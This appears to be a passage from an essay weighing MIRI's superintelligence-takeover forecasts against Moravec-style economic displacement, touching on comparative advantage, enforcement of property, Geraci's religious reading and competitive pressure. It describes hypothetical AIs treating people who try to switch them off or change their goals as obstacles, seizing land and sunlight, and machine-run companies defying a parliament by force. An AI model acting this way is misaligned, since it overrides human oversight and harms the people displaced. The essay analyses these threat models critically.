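In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity through superior ability, as easily as a modern chess program beats the best human players. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

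In this forecast, a machine could displace people without hating them. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who stands in the way is an obstacle, as a wall would be, and so is a person who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal. More resources would help with almost any goal, which brings the AI into conflict with people who need them too.

Hostile intent is therefore a poor way to tell displacement from conquest. Moravec's robot companies and MIRI's superintelligence both want land and energy, and neither wants humans dead as an end in itself. The difference is that the robot companies pay for the land and the superintelligence takes it.

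A machine might not take everything if people were useful to it, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would be. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that happy, healthy and free people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. Another page, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, compares humans to cows, which people keep for milk and meat. If people could make both directly from other materials, there would be far fewer cows. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to keep humans as livestock, but it does not show that a machine would bother to remove them. It would have a reason to do so only if people were using something it wanted or could interfere with its plans.

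A superintelligence might also give up very little by sparing humanity. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence could leave the planet alone and still collect almost all the rest. Yudkowsky rejects this hope in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The principle of comparative advantage does not show that people could produce more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could, so it might gain less from trade than from taking the light. In a passage quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, he adds that the principle never guaranteed that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. In practice, governments in North America often did both, buying land by treaty and sending soldiers to remove people who stayed.

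*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who can make a hundred cat videos a day for an AI. If only that day mattered, the AI would try to seize the person's resources even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success, provided it could use them to make more than five million videos and would lose only the trade if it failed. Trade can therefore make people richer if something already protects their property, but it does not provide that protection.

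A December 2025 review in Lawfare judged the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven, partly because the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The comparison with chess does not settle this either, because chess players start with the same pieces, so the better mind usually wins. A superintelligence that began without factories or weapons would have to get them from people or build them, and people might notice in time. How much having to acquire them would slow it down depends on how far its ability could make up for incomplete closure, meaning that it could not yet produce everything it needs to reproduce itself.

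### Who keeps hungry people out?

Displacement relies on force, even though it looks peaceful because every transaction in it is legal. People who cannot afford food can still enter someone else's land and take it, so somebody has to stop them.

*Conversation with Noah Smith* cites a textbook example in which one person is born owning all the world's resources and everybody else starves. Economists call this outcome Pareto optimal because nobody else can gain without making the owner worse off. The example does not explain why billions of starving people would respect the owner's claim.

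Keeping outbid workers off the land costs money. In the earlier auction, a robot firm could make 10,000 a year from a plot, and a worker could pay 3,000 for it. If guarding the plot costs *g* a year, the firm can bid at most 10,000 − *g*, which still beats the worker's bid if *g* is less than 7,000. If the police guard the land, taxpayers pay and the firm can again bid almost 10,000. Moravec's "completely free marketplace" therefore depends on force that is cheap or that somebody else pays for.

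Hungry people do not always fight back. In the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people, many starved in the streets of Calcutta near shops that still had food. The law protected the shops, and people weakened by hunger could not overturn it. But governments have often controlled the price of bread because they feared riots. Resistance to displacement would depend partly on how suddenly people became poor and whether they could organise while they still had some strength.

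It also matters who guards the land. Human police might refuse to shoot at a hungry crowd. Machines that obeyed human owners would not refuse, and those owners would resemble Kaczynski's ruthless elite. If the guards belonged to companies that no human controlled, machines would be using force to keep people from what they need to live. They would have bought the land, but they would keep it because they could defeat the people outside.

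People could resist displacement by voting instead of rioting. Suppose a parliament passes a law that returns some of the companies' farmland to people. If the companies obey, people can eat and the displacement stops. If the companies refuse and their machines drive off the officials sent to collect the land, displacement has become conquest. Moravec expected to prevent such a refusal by building obedience to the law into the companies. The peaceful version of his argument therefore requires that machines keep obeying property law and that voters never change that law to take land back.

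People could still dwindle without anyone using force if they chose to have fewer children. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a population of 8.2 billion would fall below one person after 33 generations, or about 800 years. That decline would be far slower than the displacement Moravec described.

### Evolution or a series of decisions?

When Moravec compared robots with invading mammals, he left out most of the people involved. Managers order the robots, shareholders decide whether to reinvest the profits, and legislators decide what a company may own. Describing this as evolution makes the decisions of firms and states look like a law of nature, which nobody can repeal or is responsible for.

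Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks that evolution takes the place of God's plan in this literature. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the belief that people will receive purified bodies to live in there. He found the same features in popular books on robotics. The writers are frustrated by bodies that learn slowly and die, and they look forward to a world of machine minds, which people will enter by uploading themselves.

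Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, names the books of Moravec and Kurzweil as the main texts of Apocalyptic AI, with Minsky, Warwick and de Garis as supporting authors. According to Geraci, these authors present the displacement of humanity as both inevitable and morally good, as ancient apocalyptic writers did with the changes they predicted. Presenting it this way discourages people from asking whether they should allow it.

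Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots. Japanese religious traditions allow man-made objects to be sacred, so people could welcome robots into the existing world without expecting them to bring about a new one. A society can therefore build many robots without thinking of them as its successors.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci argues that the religious parallels make the forecasts less likely to be true, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. This argument is weak because the world can end only once, so all earlier prophecies would have failed even if the end were coming. Missed dates count against a particular forecaster, but a forecast's resemblance to religion may explain only why it appeals to people.

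The resemblance is also much closer for some claims than others. Uploading and the resurrection of the dead have obvious religious counterparts, but Hanson's wage equations and the decline of farm horses do not. Warwick's human farms do not resemble heaven, although he hoped people might escape them by becoming cyborgs.

Geraci's own research suggests that robotics does not depend on this faith. In a survey he promoted on robotics websites, 30 per cent of enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. But when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's old workplace, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. They were building robots for other reasons, as a believer in competitive pressure would expect.

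Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Yet he also thought people were free to influence how the change began. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and compared the change to an avalanche, which something small can set off.

Joy's account of the atomic bomb supports both halves of this view. The physicists who built it feared that Hitler might get one first. That reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945, so competition cannot excuse their decision to carry on. Joy suspected that the main cause was the project's own momentum. After the war, a plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency failed, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949,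 and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

Free decisions can also make a result nearly certain. Suppose each company able to build a dangerous machine has a 1 per cent chance of deciding to do so in any year. With 100 such companies, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 63 per cent in the first year and more than 99.9 per cent over ten years. With five companies, it is about 5 per cent in the first year and 39 per cent over ten. Governments can influence how many such companies there are, for example by licensing them or restricting the supply of advanced chips, and can make each one less likely to go ahead.
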